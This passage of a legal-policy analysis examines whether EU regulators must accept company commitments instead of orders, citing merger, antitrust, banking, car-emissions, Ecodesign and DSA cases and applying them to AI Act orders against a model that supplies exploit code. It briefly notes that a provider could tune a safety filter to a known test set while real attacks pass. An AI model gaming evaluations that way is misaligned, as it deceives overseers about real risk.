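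Many arguments about AI risk rely on a similar chain of events. A model gives someone working exploit code, the person uses it against a hospital, and the hospital's defences fail. The AI Office can test the first step directly but has to estimate the others, so a provider could ask for better evidence than a plausible story. The Court in Tetra Laval wanted the Commission to show that the harm it predicted was plausible and that the ban was necessary to prevent it. Article 93 of the AI Act requires less, since a serious and substantiated concern is enough for an order, and the precautionary principle also helps the Commission. A court reviewing an AI order would probably apply the same checks on the quality of the evidence but require less certainty about the harm.

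The merger went ahead before the appeal ended. The Commission approved Tetra's purchase of Sidel on 13 January 2003, five days after lodging its appeal. Agence Europe's *Green light to Tetra Laval and Sidel merger* (2003) reported that the approval depended on several commitments.

### EDP and the burden of proof

A Portuguese case raised the question of who bears the burden of proof when the Commission has examined an offer and still cannot tell whether it would work. EDP, the country's main electricity company, and the Italian energy company ENI wanted to buy the main gas company, GDP. In December 2004 the European Commission (2004) banned the purchase because it concluded that the deal would strengthen the dominant positions of both EDP and GDP despite the commitments offered.

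The Commission's guidance at the time required the companies to show that their commitments would solve the problem. In EDP (2005), the Court of First Instance held that this guidance could not change who bears the burden of proof. *The Burden of Proof in the European Commission's Draft Notice on Remedies* (Grave, 2007) quotes the court's statement that the Commission "could not conclude that where there is doubt it must prohibit" the merger. It has to show that the merger, as changed by the commitments, would still significantly impede competition.

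Less than three months later, the same court seemed to lean the other way. General Electric had tried to buy Honeywell, and the Commission had rejected its structural commitments as impractical. The judges held that the companies had to put forward commitments that were "comprehensive and effective from all points of view", and that the Commission was not responsible for the gaps. Grave found the two rulings unclear when read together. They are consistent if designing commitments and proving harm are separate tasks, as Vande Walle treats them. The companies have to design the commitments and supply the information needed to judge them. Once they have done so properly, the Commission can ban the changed merger only if it proves that the merger would still be harmful.

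EDP won this legal point but lost the case. The court found that the Commission had made a mistake about the gas markets, which were not yet open to competition, but that the concerns about electricity were enough to support the ban. In its statement on the ruling, *Europees Hof bevestigt verbod op fusie Portugese energiebedrijven* (2005), the Commission said it had been right to block the deal "in the absence of adequate remedies".

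A model provider might cite EDP to argue that the Commission must prove the model would remain dangerous with the filter in place. Merger law resolves doubt about a commitment in the companies' favour, but that rule is harder to justify for a filter. A mistake about a merger commitment may mean higher prices for customers, while a mistake about a filter may leave hospitals without their computers. A court that took the precautionary principle seriously would be reluctant to resolve all doubt against the Commission, particularly when the provider knows the filter best.

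### Does the case reach beyond mergers?

The duty to consider an offer extends fairly easily to other regulators. The Court required the Commission to examine Tetra's promises because they affected whether the predicted harm would occur, as any credible offer to reduce a risk does. A regulator that refuses to consider an offer because of its category leaves out something relevant to its own prediction, whatever statute it applies.

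Merger law also requires the Commission to accept commitments that remove the problem and approve the merger, but this duty comes from the wording of the Merger Regulation. The companies only have to bring the merger within the limit that the lawmakers set. They do not have to show that their commitments would protect competition as surely as a ban, which would be almost impossible because a merger that never happens cannot harm anyone. The AI Act has no such rule for a model modified by commitments, and it leaves the Commission more room to decide how much risk is acceptable.

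Vande Walle also argues that proportionality requires the Commission to accept the less burdensome of two commitments for the companies when both would be effective. Like the limited rule that survived Alrosa, this duty applies to a choice between two commitments, not between a commitment and an order.

He is equally clear that proportionality does not require a regulator to accept an inadequate offer. In Cementbouw, two companies had gained joint control of CVK, a Dutch group of building-material producers, in a deal that also made CVK dominant. They first offered to end their joint control. The Commission instead approved the deal on the condition that they dissolve CVK, which they had also committed to do. The courts upheld the decision because the first offer would have left CVK dominant.

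A provider could get part of the benefit of the merger rule by installing a filter before the Commission decides. Once merging companies properly offer a commitment, the Commission must assess the merger as changed by that commitment. An offer to install a filter, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged until the provider installs it. After that, the Commission could hardly rely on tests of a version that is no longer available. It would need to test the new version or explain why the old results still apply.

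### Withdrawing a model

The closest parallel in the AI Act to a merger ban is the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Like a merger ban, a withdrawal stops a company from doing something valuable that it could otherwise lawfully do. In a dispute about withdrawal, the provider's commitment would be less burdensome than the order, because installing a filter costs far less than leaving the European market and lets customers keep using the model for ordinary programming. If the filter would reduce the risk to the level the Commission has lawfully chosen, a withdrawal would fail the necessity test.

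The parallel is limited because a merger regulator that rejects a commitment can only ban the merger, whereas the Commission can order the provider to install the filter. The necessity test would then rule out withdrawing the model, but it would not give the provider a right to a commitment instead of an order. Tetra Laval is therefore a strong precedent for a provider trying to keep its model on the market, but gives little support to one that objects only to receiving an order.

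The two situations may match, though, until an evaluation has raised serious concern. If the Commission tried to withdraw a model before then, which Article 93 does not expressly rule out, it could not yet order the filter as a way to mitigate a systemic risk. A commitment would then be the only binding way to get the filter without withdrawing the model, much as in a merger case, and the Commission would need a very good reason to refuse it without examining it.

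Even then, the public is less protected during negotiations over a model than during a merger review. Companies normally cannot complete a merger before the review ends, and Tetra could not vote with the shares it had bought, so the Commission could study an offer with little harm in the meantime. A model already on the market keeps answering hackers' questions while the two sides negotiate. The Commission could therefore reasonably insist on a temporary restriction, such as switching off the coding features for anonymous users, while it tests whether the filter works.

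## Google: refused commitments in one case, the choice of remedy in another

Google's complaint is closer to the question than Alrosa's, which was about a commitment, or Tetra Laval's, which was about a ban. Google offered commitments, but the Commission refused them, then issued an order and fined it €2.42 billion. When Google objected in court, the judges had to decide whether a regulator that has started negotiating commitments may change its mind.

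### Three offers, then a fine

The Google Shopping case concerned services that compare a product's prices across online shops. From November 2009, rivals complained that Google displayed its own comparison results prominently, with pictures, while theirs appeared only as ordinary links. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Ninth Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2021), the Commission sent Google a preliminary assessment in March 2013, the first step towards a commitments decision under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003. Google denied breaking the law but offered commitments in April 2013, October 2013 and January 2014. Under the last offer, it would have shown three rival services beside its own.

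The Commission nearly accepted Google's third offer of commitments. Between May and August 2014 it wrote to the complainants that the offer could meet its concerns and that it intended to reject their complaints. Nineteen of them sent objections. In September the Commission told Google that it could not accept the commitments, and in April 2015 it returned to the ordinary infringement procedure under Article 7. Its decision of June 2017 ordered Google to end the infringement, report how it had done so, and pay daily penalties if it did not comply.

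The order let Google choose how to comply, and Google let rivals bid for places in its shopping box alongside its own shopping service. This was fairly close to the offer the Commission had refused. But the order imposed a legal duty to treat rivals equally, and it came with a finding of infringement that rivals have since used to sue for damages.

### What Google argued and what the judges answered

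Google mainly argued that it had not broken the law. It raised the commitments only in its fallback argument, that even if it had, it should not pay a fine. Under Recital 13 of Regulation 1/2003, commitment decisions are not appropriate where the Commission intends to impose a fine. Google inferred that by opening a commitments procedure, the Commission had accepted that the case did not warrant a fine.

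The General Court disagreed. The regulation gives the Commission "a margin of discretion" in choosing between Articles 7 and 9. Since Article 9 provides only that the Commission "may" make commitments binding, it can start a commitments procedure and later abandon it for the ordinary one. The judges gave three examples of when it may turn back:

- It considers the commitments insufficient.
- The facts or the competition problems turn out to be wider than it first thought.
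- It considers a finding of infringement "more appropriate, for reasons of general competition policy".

Google could not rely on its expectations either. EU law protects an expectation only if an authority has given precise assurances, and the judges saw opening a commitments procedure as a provisional choice. If the AI Office told a model provider that its filter looked adequate, then heard from hospitals that it wasn't, the earlier statement would give the provider little protection.

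Only the policy example damages the argument for a duty to accept commitments, because it seems to let the Commission refuse one that would solve the problem completely. The other two examples concern offers that would not fully solve the problem. Together with the statement in Alrosa that the Commission has wide discretion to accept or reject commitments, the policy example makes such a duty very hard to establish in competition law.

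The ruling is still narrower than it looks. Google used the refused commitments to attack the fine, not the order. By then the judges had already upheld the order because they accepted the finding of abuse in comparison shopping. Nobody asked them to decide whether Google's last offer would have worked as well, and they did not mention proportionality when they addressed the commitments. The Commission had turned back from commitments essentially because it found them insufficient, so the judges also didn't need the policy example to decide the case.

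The policy example also depends on the order containing a finding of infringement. An order to mitigate a risk under Article 93 of the AI Act contains no such finding, so the Commission could hardly use its wish for a ruling on the law as a reason to refuse an adequate filter.

The judgment mildly supports the weaker duty to consider an offer. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body supporting Google, complained that the Commission had not properly explained why it could impose a fine after starting down the commitments route. The judges found the explanation sufficient. In its decision, the Commission had taken fifteen paragraphs to explain why it left that route and several more to explain why it could then impose a fine. The case therefore leaves open what would happen if a regulator dropped the talks without explanation.

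Google also asked the judges to exclude the period of negotiations, which it dated from May 2012 to March 2015, when calculating the fine. The judges refused because Google had continued the conduct throughout. Duration also counts towards fines under the AI Act, so a provider that negotiates for a year while its model keeps helping hackers may get a larger fine because of that year.

Google appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2024. All four grounds of appeal concerned whether Google's conduct was an abuse, not the commitments or the choice of procedure. The General Court's 2021 reasoning on those points therefore stands, but without the higher court's endorsement. The General Court took that reasoning largely from its own 2016 judgment in a case about French bank cards.

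### The ranking of remedies in Article 7(1)

One rule in Regulation 1/2003 does make the Commission prefer a gentler measure. Once the Commission has found an infringement, Article 7(1) lets it impose behavioural remedies or structural ones, such as a forced sale. It may impose a structural remedy only if there is "no equally effective behavioural remedy", or if any equally effective behavioural remedy would burden the company more, a condition quoted in slides on EU remedies published by the US Department of Justice.

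Suppose the Commission wants a company to sell a business, which would cost the company €5 billion, and rules on conduct would work equally well. If complying with the rules would cost €5 billion or less, the Commission may not order the sale. If it would cost more, perhaps because outside monitors would have to watch the company for twenty years, the Commission may. If the rules would work less well than a sale, the clause does not prevent the sale, but the sale must still be proportionate to the infringement.

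This clause writes the necessity test into legislation and adds a tie-break. *Structural vs. Behavioral Remedies* (2020) argues that behavioural remedies only seem to have priority because the drafting is convoluted. It rewrites the clause so that the Commission could impose a behavioural remedy only if no structural remedy were more effective and no equally effective one were less burdensome. This goes too far, because the actual clause restricts only structural remedies and does not forbid the Commission to choose a less effective behavioural one. But the article is right that the clause gives behavioural remedies little priority. A plain necessity test would already rule out the sale in the €3 billion example, so the clause changes the result only when the two remedies are equally effective and equally burdensome.

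The clause compares two kinds of order, so it does not require the Commission to prefer commitments. It protects a company from a forced sale when rules on conduct would do, but the Commission can impose those rules itself and does not have to accept the company's version. Article 9 of the same regulation has no similar clause, though the lawmakers could have adapted the wording from two articles earlier if they had wanted the Commission to try commitments before orders.

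A company can still use an offer as evidence against a forced sale. If it proposes a detailed plan for changing its conduct, the Commission has to explain why the plan would be less effective or more burdensome than a sale. If the explanation fails, the Commission cannot force the sale, but it may still order the company to carry out the plan.

Orders under Article 7 are also often less demanding than the argument for commitments assumes. Wolters Kluwer's *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?* counts 57 decisions under Article 7 and 51 commitment decisions under Article 9. *EC study advocates for faster and more efficient EU antitrust remedies*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that only 20% of the Article 7 decisions required anything beyond stopping the infringement, whereas every commitment decision contains specific measures. A company told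 only to stop may have more freedom than one that has promised extensive product changes and a trustee to check them, although it also faces a finding of infringement and often a fine.

### The advertising-technology decision

The Commission also had to consider the clause in a second case against Google. When someone opens a news site, software sells the advertising space as the page loads. Google supplies the tool many publishers use to sell their space, tools advertisers use to buy it, and AdX, an exchange where the two sides meet, so it acts for both sellers and buyers while running the market between them. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology* (2025) announced on 5 September 2025 that Google had abused its position by favouring its own services. The Commission ordered Google to stop doing so and to end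 its "inherent conflicts of interest", and gave it 60 days to explain how it would comply.

The Commission did not order a sale, but Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, said that a structural remedy, such as selling part of the business, appeared at that stage to be the only effective way to end the conflict (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). According to the news service MLex, the Commission would assess Google's proposal and, if it fell short, impose its own remedy after hearing Google. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte saw this as an important shift from the Commission's earlier view that only a sale would do. The Commission seems to have changed its procedure more than its opinion, given what Ribera said the same day.

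Google submitted its plan in November. The Star's *Google offers EU to change adtech policy, no divestment* (2025) described it as broadly similar to what Google had offered in a parallel American case. The plan would let publishers set different minimum prices for different bidders and make Google's tools work better with those of competitors. Google maintained that the plan fully addressed the decision "without a disruptive break-up", but said it would still appeal.

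Google's plan differs from a commitment under Article 9 because the order already exists. Google is closer to the position of the owner of the chestnut tree in Berlin. The authority has set the aim, the company proposes a means, and the authority decides whether it is good enough. Inviting a proposal first probably also protects the Commission in court. If it later orders a sale, it can show that it examined the behavioural remedy Google thought best and explain where it fails.

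Whether a sale would satisfy Article 7(1) depends largely on how one describes the aim, as it did with Scottish alcohol prices. Bans on particular practices might be enough if the aim is to stop Google favouring its own exchange, provided that someone can check what the software does. But if the aim is to end the conflict of interest, rules on conduct can hardly be as effective as a sale, because Google would still own both sides and the exchange, and would still profit from favouring itself.

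The Commission's order uses the broader description, which makes a sale easier to justify. Google can object that Article 7 allows only what is necessary to end the infringement, and that it infringed the law by exploiting the conflict, not by having it. The Commission can answer that the remedy must end the infringement "effectively". The preamble to the regulation also allows for structural changes where a company's structure creates a substantial risk of lasting or repeated infringement. The Commission's answer seems stronger if Google kept finding new ways to favour itself after giving up old ones, and much weaker if the bans would stop it from doing so.

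### An American judge says no to a sale

In September 2026 a US federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, decided the remedy in the American case (Kirkwood, 2026, *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*). The Department of Justice had asked her to make Google sell its exchange and give up its publisher tool. Brinkema found a break-up "neither realistic nor needed", partly because the parts of Google's system are tightly integrated. She instead ordered Google to connect its tools to Prebid, software that lets publishers offer their space to several exchanges at once. Google must also drop pricing rules that held back rival exchanges, let publishers take their data to competing tools, and stop favouring its own tools when it bids for certain advertising space.

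The ruling does not bind the Commission, but Google can point to a detailed behavioural remedy that a court has examined and found sufficient. Under Article 7(1), the Commission would have to explain why the same remedy would fail in Europe. It could argue that the two cases differ in scope. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, notes that the American court did not find Google's tools for advertisers unlawful, whereas the Commission's case also covers Google's power on the buying side. A remedy designed for the American findings may therefore leave part of the European problem unaddressed.

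Waiting may settle some of this, since the Commission can see whether the American remedy works before it decides. But publishers lose money for as long as the conflict continues. In September 2026, a year after the fine, the Commission had neither accepted Google's plan nor ordered a sale. Euractiv's *Un an après, l'UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement des activités* (2026) described the American ruling as a new obstacle to a break-up.

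### The reform of Regulation 1/2003

The Commission is revising the regulation, and a study of past remedies, summarised by the law firm Paul Weiss, recommended reconsidering the rule in Article 7(1) that puts structural remedies second. The study found that fewer than half of the remedies had achieved their aims and that purely behavioural ones were the least likely to work. These results give the Commission a reason to doubt a company's claim that new rules on conduct will be enough. They do not prove that a sale would have worked better in the same cases, since the Commission may have chosen rules on conduct where a sale was impractical.

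Articles 7 and 9 of Regulation 1/2003 still apply as they stood when Google made its offers. The European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* records a public consultation from July to October 2025 and a workshop in December. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that a proposal was due between July and September 2026, with member states to agree on it from 2027. The Commission appears not to have published a proposal by early December 2026.

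If lawmakers delete the ranking, Google would lose the tie-break and a clear sentence to cite in court. It could still argue that a sale is unnecessary when conduct rules would work equally well, because that argument rests on the Treaty, which a regulation cannot override.

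## Deposit insurance and car emissions: lawmakers replacing voluntary schemes

Google was one company negotiating with one regulator. Lawmakers face a similar choice for a whole industry when companies already run a voluntary scheme and a compulsory one would serve the same purpose. *Federal Republic of Germany v European Parliament and Council* (1997), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Communities on insurance for bank deposits, deals most directly with that choice.

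### Five banks out of 300

A deposit-guarantee scheme repays customers, up to a limit, if their bank fails. In 1986 the Commission recommended such schemes to the member states. By 1992 it had decided that this non-binding recommendation had not fully worked, and had proposed a law. The resulting directive of 1994 required banks to join a scheme covering each depositor for at least 20,000 ecus, the unit of account that preceded the euro. Some countries could keep a limit of 15,000 ecus until the end of 1999. Germany voted against the directive and then sued to have it annulled.

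The Association of German Banks had run a voluntary fund since 1976, and Germany said it had always worked well. In October 1993 only five of 300 credit institutions were outside a guarantee scheme, and they held few deposits. Germany argued that banks would join without being forced to because membership helps them compete for customers. It said the directive could have been less restrictive, either by allowing voluntary schemes in countries that preferred them or by requiring banks only to tell their customers whether they belonged to a scheme.

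The Court rejected both. Lawmakers wanted a minimum guarantee for all deposits in the Community, and some member states had no scheme at all. Customers who were told that their bank had no insurance would still have been uninsured. The Court added that lawmakers cannot respect every established national practice when they harmonise national rules, and that only Germany had claimed voluntary membership as an established practice.

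Germany had cited the five banks to show that compulsion was unnecessary. The Court used the same figure to show that compulsion was not excessive, since the rule "merely compels those few credit institutions to join". Both can be true, because when a rule changes the behaviour of only five banks, its benefit and total burden are both small. But the Court measured the burden by counting banks and did not consider what membership would cost each one. Any of the five could fairly have complained that the willingness of 295 others to pay did not reduce its own contributions. The argument about the aim is stronger, because if lawmakers want to protect every deposit, a scheme that leaves out five banks does not achieve that, however small the banks are.

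The directive accepted some substitutes. A member state could exempt a bank that belonged to a different system, which kept the bank itself liquid and solvent, if depositors were at least as well protected. That system had to exist already, have enough money and not depend on a state guarantee. A bank that a scheme had expelled could also keep taking deposits if national law and its supervisor allowed it and it had arranged equivalent cover. A bank with an equally effective alternative could therefore be allowed to operate outside a scheme, but only because lawmakers had provided for this in the directive and set the conditions.

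The Court reviewed the lawmakers' choices about as lightly as it had in Fedesa. It explained why when it considered another part of the directive, a temporary rule that stopped branches abroad from offering more cover than the local scheme. Germany had proposed that authorities step in only when a market disturbance was imminent. The Court answered that lawmakers could choose to prevent the risk in general, and that it could not replace their assessment with its own. It did not repeat this explanation for compulsory membership, but its review there was hardly stricter.

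The judgment helps an authority when a few companies in an industry hold out. In some ways the case for compulsion would be stronger for AI than for banks. Customers of the 295 insured banks kept their insurance whatever the other five did, but if nine out of ten AI providers blocked requests for malicious software, hackers could move to the tenth. The judgment helps less against a single provider that offers a binding commitment, because the commitment would cover everyone the order would cover.

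*Vodafone* (2010) was a challenge to EU price caps on mobile calls made abroad. Before proposing the caps, the European Commission considered self-regulation in its *Impact Assessment of Policy Options* (2006), but set it aside because the industry had made no general proposal and many operators denied that there was a problem. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010), the judges upheld the caps partly because the Commission had studied the alternatives exhaustively. The alternative they discussed was a cap on wholesale prices alone, so the case shows the value of examining alternatives but doesn't settle when a voluntary scheme would be good enough.

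### The carmakers' promise

Germany's voluntary fund at least did what it promised for the banks that joined. The car industry's promise on carbon dioxide emissions is a harder test of whether a voluntary scheme can be equally effective, and it can be checked against yearly figures.

In 1998 ACEA, the European carmakers' association, promised that its members' new cars would emit no more than 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre on average by 2008. *EU: Cars: Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a page on the technical reference site DieselNet, gives the 1995 level as 186 grams, so the target required a cut of about 25%. The Japanese and Korean associations, JAMA and KAMA, made similar promises for 2009.

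The carmakers were under some pressure, because the European Commission had promised to consider binding legislation if the talks with ACEA failed, and later announced it would propose a law if ACEA missed the target. But there was no fine for missing it, and the target applied to each association's members collectively, so no single company was responsible for reaching it.

The table gives the associations' averages in grams per kilometre. DieselNet's figures include a 0.7% reduction to allow for a change in the official test after the associations had made their promises.

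| Year | ACEA | JAMA | KAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 176.6 | 185.5 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 173.7 | 183.5 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 169.7 | 167.5 |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 166.2 | 166.6 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 159.5 | 161.1 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 |

ACEA delivered nearly three-quarters of the cut it promised, missing its target by 12.3 grams. A year later, JAMA and KAMA missed theirs by 2.6 and 1.8 grams.

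ACEA's promise seemed to be working at first. Its interim target for 2003 was a range of 165 to 170 grams, and its average was already within that range in 2000. Part of the progress came from a switch to diesel, which rose from 31% of new cars in 2000 to 52% in 2007. In 2000 the average new diesel car emitted about 17 grams less than the average petrol car. Progress later slowed, and ACEA's average fell by only one gram between 2004 and 2006. According to a summary of one monitoring report, published by the European Parliament, ACEA still promised its best efforts but could no longer confirm the statement it had used to conclude earlier reports. The interim target was so easy that a regulator relying on it would have been reassured for years.

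### The binding limit

In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and 95 grams from 2020. Each manufacturer received its own target, based on the weight of its cars, and had to pay an "excess emissions premium" if it missed that target. It could choose its own technology, offset dirtier models with cleaner ones and pool its results with other manufacturers. Like the order to protect the Augsburg gas pipe, the regulation required a result but did not prescribe how to achieve it.

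The limit was not especially strict. It was only 10 grams below the level ACEA had promised for 2008, and manufacturers had until 2015 to meet it in full. The EU had earlier aimed for 120 grams by 2012. The regulation kept 120 grams as the overall objective but left the last 10 grams to other measures, such as biofuels.

Official figures suggested the law worked well. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024), average emissions measured in the laboratory fell by 16%, from 145.7 grams in 2009 to 122.3 in 2019. Between 2013 and 2019 only a few manufacturers missed their targets, mostly makers of luxury sports cars, and they paid about €20 million in all.

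Emissions on the road fell by less than 7%. Cars emitted about 17% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2009, and around 38% more in 2018. The auditors attribute the widening gap mainly to manufacturers exploiting loopholes in the laboratory test, which dated from the 1970s. A stricter test became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017, and studies estimate that it closed about half the gap.

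Road emissions began to fall steadily only from 2020, when the 95-gram target took effect, mostly because electric cars rose from 2.2% of new registrations in 2019 to 13.5% in 2022. Between 2010 and 2022, road emissions from new diesel cars stayed level and those from new petrol cars fell by only 4.6%, because heavier cars and more powerful engines offset the gains from better technology. Manufacturers paid almost €0.5 billion in premiums for 2020. The auditors estimate that they may have avoided up to €13 billion more because of the regulation's allowances, including one that counted each low-emission car more than once.

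Average emissions have continued to fall, though not every year. The European Environment Agency's provisional figure for 2025, measured under the new test, is 96.7 grams, down from 106.7 in 2024, mainly because fully electric cars reached 18.9% of registrations. The agency's longer series shows no reduction in 2024, when the electric share slipped. Lawmakers have also given manufacturers more time to meet their targets, which will be assessed over 2025 to 2027 together instead of year by year.

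The new test did not solve the measurement problem for plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery and a combustion engine. Officials had assumed that people would drive them mostly on electricity. Fuel meters in cars registered in 2021 showed road emissions 3.5 times as high as in the laboratory. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, reports that emissions were six times as high in EU data for 2024, and that the gap has grown every year since 2021.

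### Did compulsion make the difference?

The average laboratory figure for all new cars fell by about 2.3 grams a year both under the voluntary promises, between 2000 and 2008, and under the regulation, between 2009 and 2019. This makes it harder to conclude that the promises failed and the law succeeded.

That comparison leaves out the drop of 7.9 grams between 2008 and 2009, the largest relative fall since monitoring began. Adding it to either period would make that period look better, but it is unclear which one it belongs to. The promises were still in effect, but the regulation had been in preparation since 2007 and became law in April 2009, nearly three years before its first limits applied. Manufacturers may already have been preparing for it.

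Carmakers also had other reasons to sell cleaner cars. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributes the fuel-saving models of 2008 to record oil prices, new car taxes based on CO2 and the coming regulation. The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) links part of the 2009 fall in emissions to the financial crisis and to scrappage schemes, which paid people to replace old cars. Buyers moved to smaller models, and they might have done so even if the industry's promise had remained voluntary.

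The years after 2020 raise the same difficulty. The target became much stricter, manufacturers received extra credit for low-emission cars, and many governments offered buyers subsidies, tax relief or free parking. Nobody knows how well a voluntary target of 95 grams would have worked with the same subsidies. The binding limits replaced the old promises across the whole EU market, so there is no control group. Carmakers also faced the threat of legislation from the beginning of the voluntary period, so their record in those years does not clearly show what they would have done if left alone.

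By 2007 ACEA was 17 grams above its 2008 target, which gave lawmakers good reason to think that another voluntary commitment would not work as well as legislation. A company can't use the necessity test to defend a scheme that is missing its target.

The history provides much less evidence about binding commitments. If each manufacturer had offered its own target and the Commission had been able to fine it for missing that target, the arrangement would have closely resembled the regulation. It would have had the same weakness, because the loopholes were in the test. Similarly, if the AI Office checks a provider's filter with a fixed set of attacks that the provider can learn in advance, the filter may block all of them and still let through the ones hackers use, whether the provider installed it under an order or a commitment.

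### A statutory preference for self-regulation

In October 2009, six months after replacing the carmakers' promise, EU lawmakers adopted the Ecodesign Directive (2009/125). It allowed the Commission to set environmental requirements for products that affect energy use, such as refrigerators and printers. Its preamble gave priority to alternatives such as industry self-regulation where these were likely to achieve the policy's objectives faster or more cheaply than mandatory requirements.

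This comes closer to a duty to accept commitments than anything in the AI Act. It has the same structure as the argument from proportionality, since an industry that could reach the objective at lower cost had a claim to try before the Commission wrote rules. But the preamble is not binding on its own, and the articles left the judgment to the Commission. The Commission had to assess each agreement against criteria that included openness to new members, industry participation, measurable targets with interim stages, and credible monitoring. The preference also applied only when the Commission was deciding whether to write rules for a type of product, so an individual manufacturer could not use it as a defence against an order for breaking existing rules.

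The Commission's 2016 guidelines asked for signatories that together sold at least 80% of the products concerned. Germany's deposit schemes, which covered about 98% of institutions, would have easily passed a similar test. The difference makes sense given each law's purpose, because how many outsiders a voluntary scheme can work with depends on the harm that one of them can do. If one printer maker stays outside an agreement, its machines waste some electricity but the energy savings from everyone else's remain, whereas if a bank outside a guarantee scheme fails, its customers can lose their deposits.

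In 2013 the Commission accepted a voluntary agreement among manufacturers of printers and copiers instead of proposing binding requirements. By 2020 it wanted more, including better reuse of cartridges, and announced that it would regulate unless the industry reached an ambitious new agreement within six months. The manufacturers drafted one, but in its 2022 work plan the Commission judged it inadequate and turned to binding rules. Under the preference for self-regulation, the industry got two attempts at an agreement, but the Commission did not have to accept a draft that fell short of its new aims.

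Regulation 2024/1781, which replaced the directive, still lets companies propose a self-regulation measure as an alternative to binding requirements, but it drops the statement of priority. Companies must show, among other things, that the measure would improve products quickly or at lower cost and that the signatories account for at least 80% of units sold. If the Commission accepts the measure, it adds it to an official list. According to the preamble, companies can then legitimately expect the Commission not to impose its own requirements on that product group. Google had no such protection, because the Commission never formally accepted its offers. The Commission can still ask for a revised version of a listed measure at any time, and if the measure no longer meets the criteria, the Commission can remove it from the list and regulate.

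## TikTok Lite and AliExpress: commitments under the Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, the Commission negotiates with one company at a time over a suspected breach, much as it would with a model provider, whereas Europe's printer makers negotiated over rules for a whole industry. The law's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the systemic risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal goods or harm to children (Article 34), and reduce those risks (Article 35). The Commission enforces both duties, and its decisions are probably the best guide to how it would handle commitments on AI risks, especially as the commitments clause in this law was the model for Article 75b of the AI Act.

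### The clause and its neighbours

That clause, Article 71, lets a platform offer commitments at any time during proceedings "to ensure compliance" with the law. The Commission "may" make them binding and close the case, and it can reopen the case on the same grounds as in competition law, such as a breach of the commitments. If it considers that the commitments would not ensure effective compliance, it must reject them in a reasoned decision "when concluding the proceedings".

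The Commission doesn't have to give its reasons for rejecting a platform's commitments until it concludes the proceedings, so the platform may first read them in the decision that finds it in breach. Officials will presumably have told it something earlier, but the law doesn't require them to. The written reasons are therefore more useful to a platform that wants to sue than to one that wants to improve its offer.

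Article 73 of the Digital Services Act makes a duty to accept commitments harder to establish than it is under the AI Act. If the Commission finds a breach, it "shall" adopt a non-compliance decision, which must order the platform to comply. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission only "may" order measures. So once the Commission has found a breach, a platform can hardly argue that the order was unnecessary. It has to argue that the Commission should have accepted its offer before reaching a finding, and a court would then have to rule that the regulator was obliged to drop an investigation that was about to establish a breach.

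### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app that uses less data, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching and liking videos, following creators, inviting friends and logging in every day. Users could exchange the points for gift cards or for virtual coins to send to creators. According to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*, TikTok restricted the rewards to adults who had verified their age and capped them at about one euro a day.

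The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and warned that it might suspend the programme as an interim measure. Two days later TikTok suspended it voluntarily. On 5 August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission announced in *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) that it had made binding TikTok's commitments to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another one that got round the withdrawal. This was the first case the Commission closed under the Act.

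The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 5 sierpnia 2024 r* (2024), the official summary of the decision, shows that the settlement left undecided whether TikTok had broken the law. The Commission suspected that TikTok had done so by launching the programme without first assessing the risk of addiction, and separately by doing too little to reduce that risk. TikTok answered that it did not need a full assessment because a preliminary analysis had found no critical effect on systemic risks, and that its safeguards were adequate. It offered the commitments without admitting a breach.

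On proportionality, the Commission reasoned that TikTok had not offered any less onerous commitments that would meet its concerns as adequately, which is almost word for word the test from Alrosa. The Commission also argued that milder measures would have failed because the programme rewarded people for spending time on the app, so it created the risk by design and extra safeguards could not remove it. That is debatable, since a much lower cap on earnings might have reduced the risk substantially. But TikTok offered only the withdrawal, and under Alrosa the Commission did not have to look for alternatives itself.

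The Commission thought compliance would be easy to monitor. Before launching any new feature that could critically affect the risks TikTok poses, the company must assess the feature's risks and send the results to the Commission. The Commission would therefore hear about a replacement programme in advance, but only if TikTok recognised that the programme needed an assessment. The two sides had already disagreed about when a feature needs one. But the decision records the Commission's view that a feature directly rewarding time on the app can need an assessment, so TikTok would find it harder to make the same excuse again.

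The case is an awkward precedent for a model provider. The commitment the Commission accepted fastest, a complete withdrawal, was also the most burdensome one available. It was easy to accept because anyone can see whether a programme is still running. In the malicious-software example, the provider could probably settle as quickly by switching off its model's coding features in the EU. But it wants to keep those features and add a filter, and officials cannot tell whether a filter works just by looking.

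### AliExpress settles half a case

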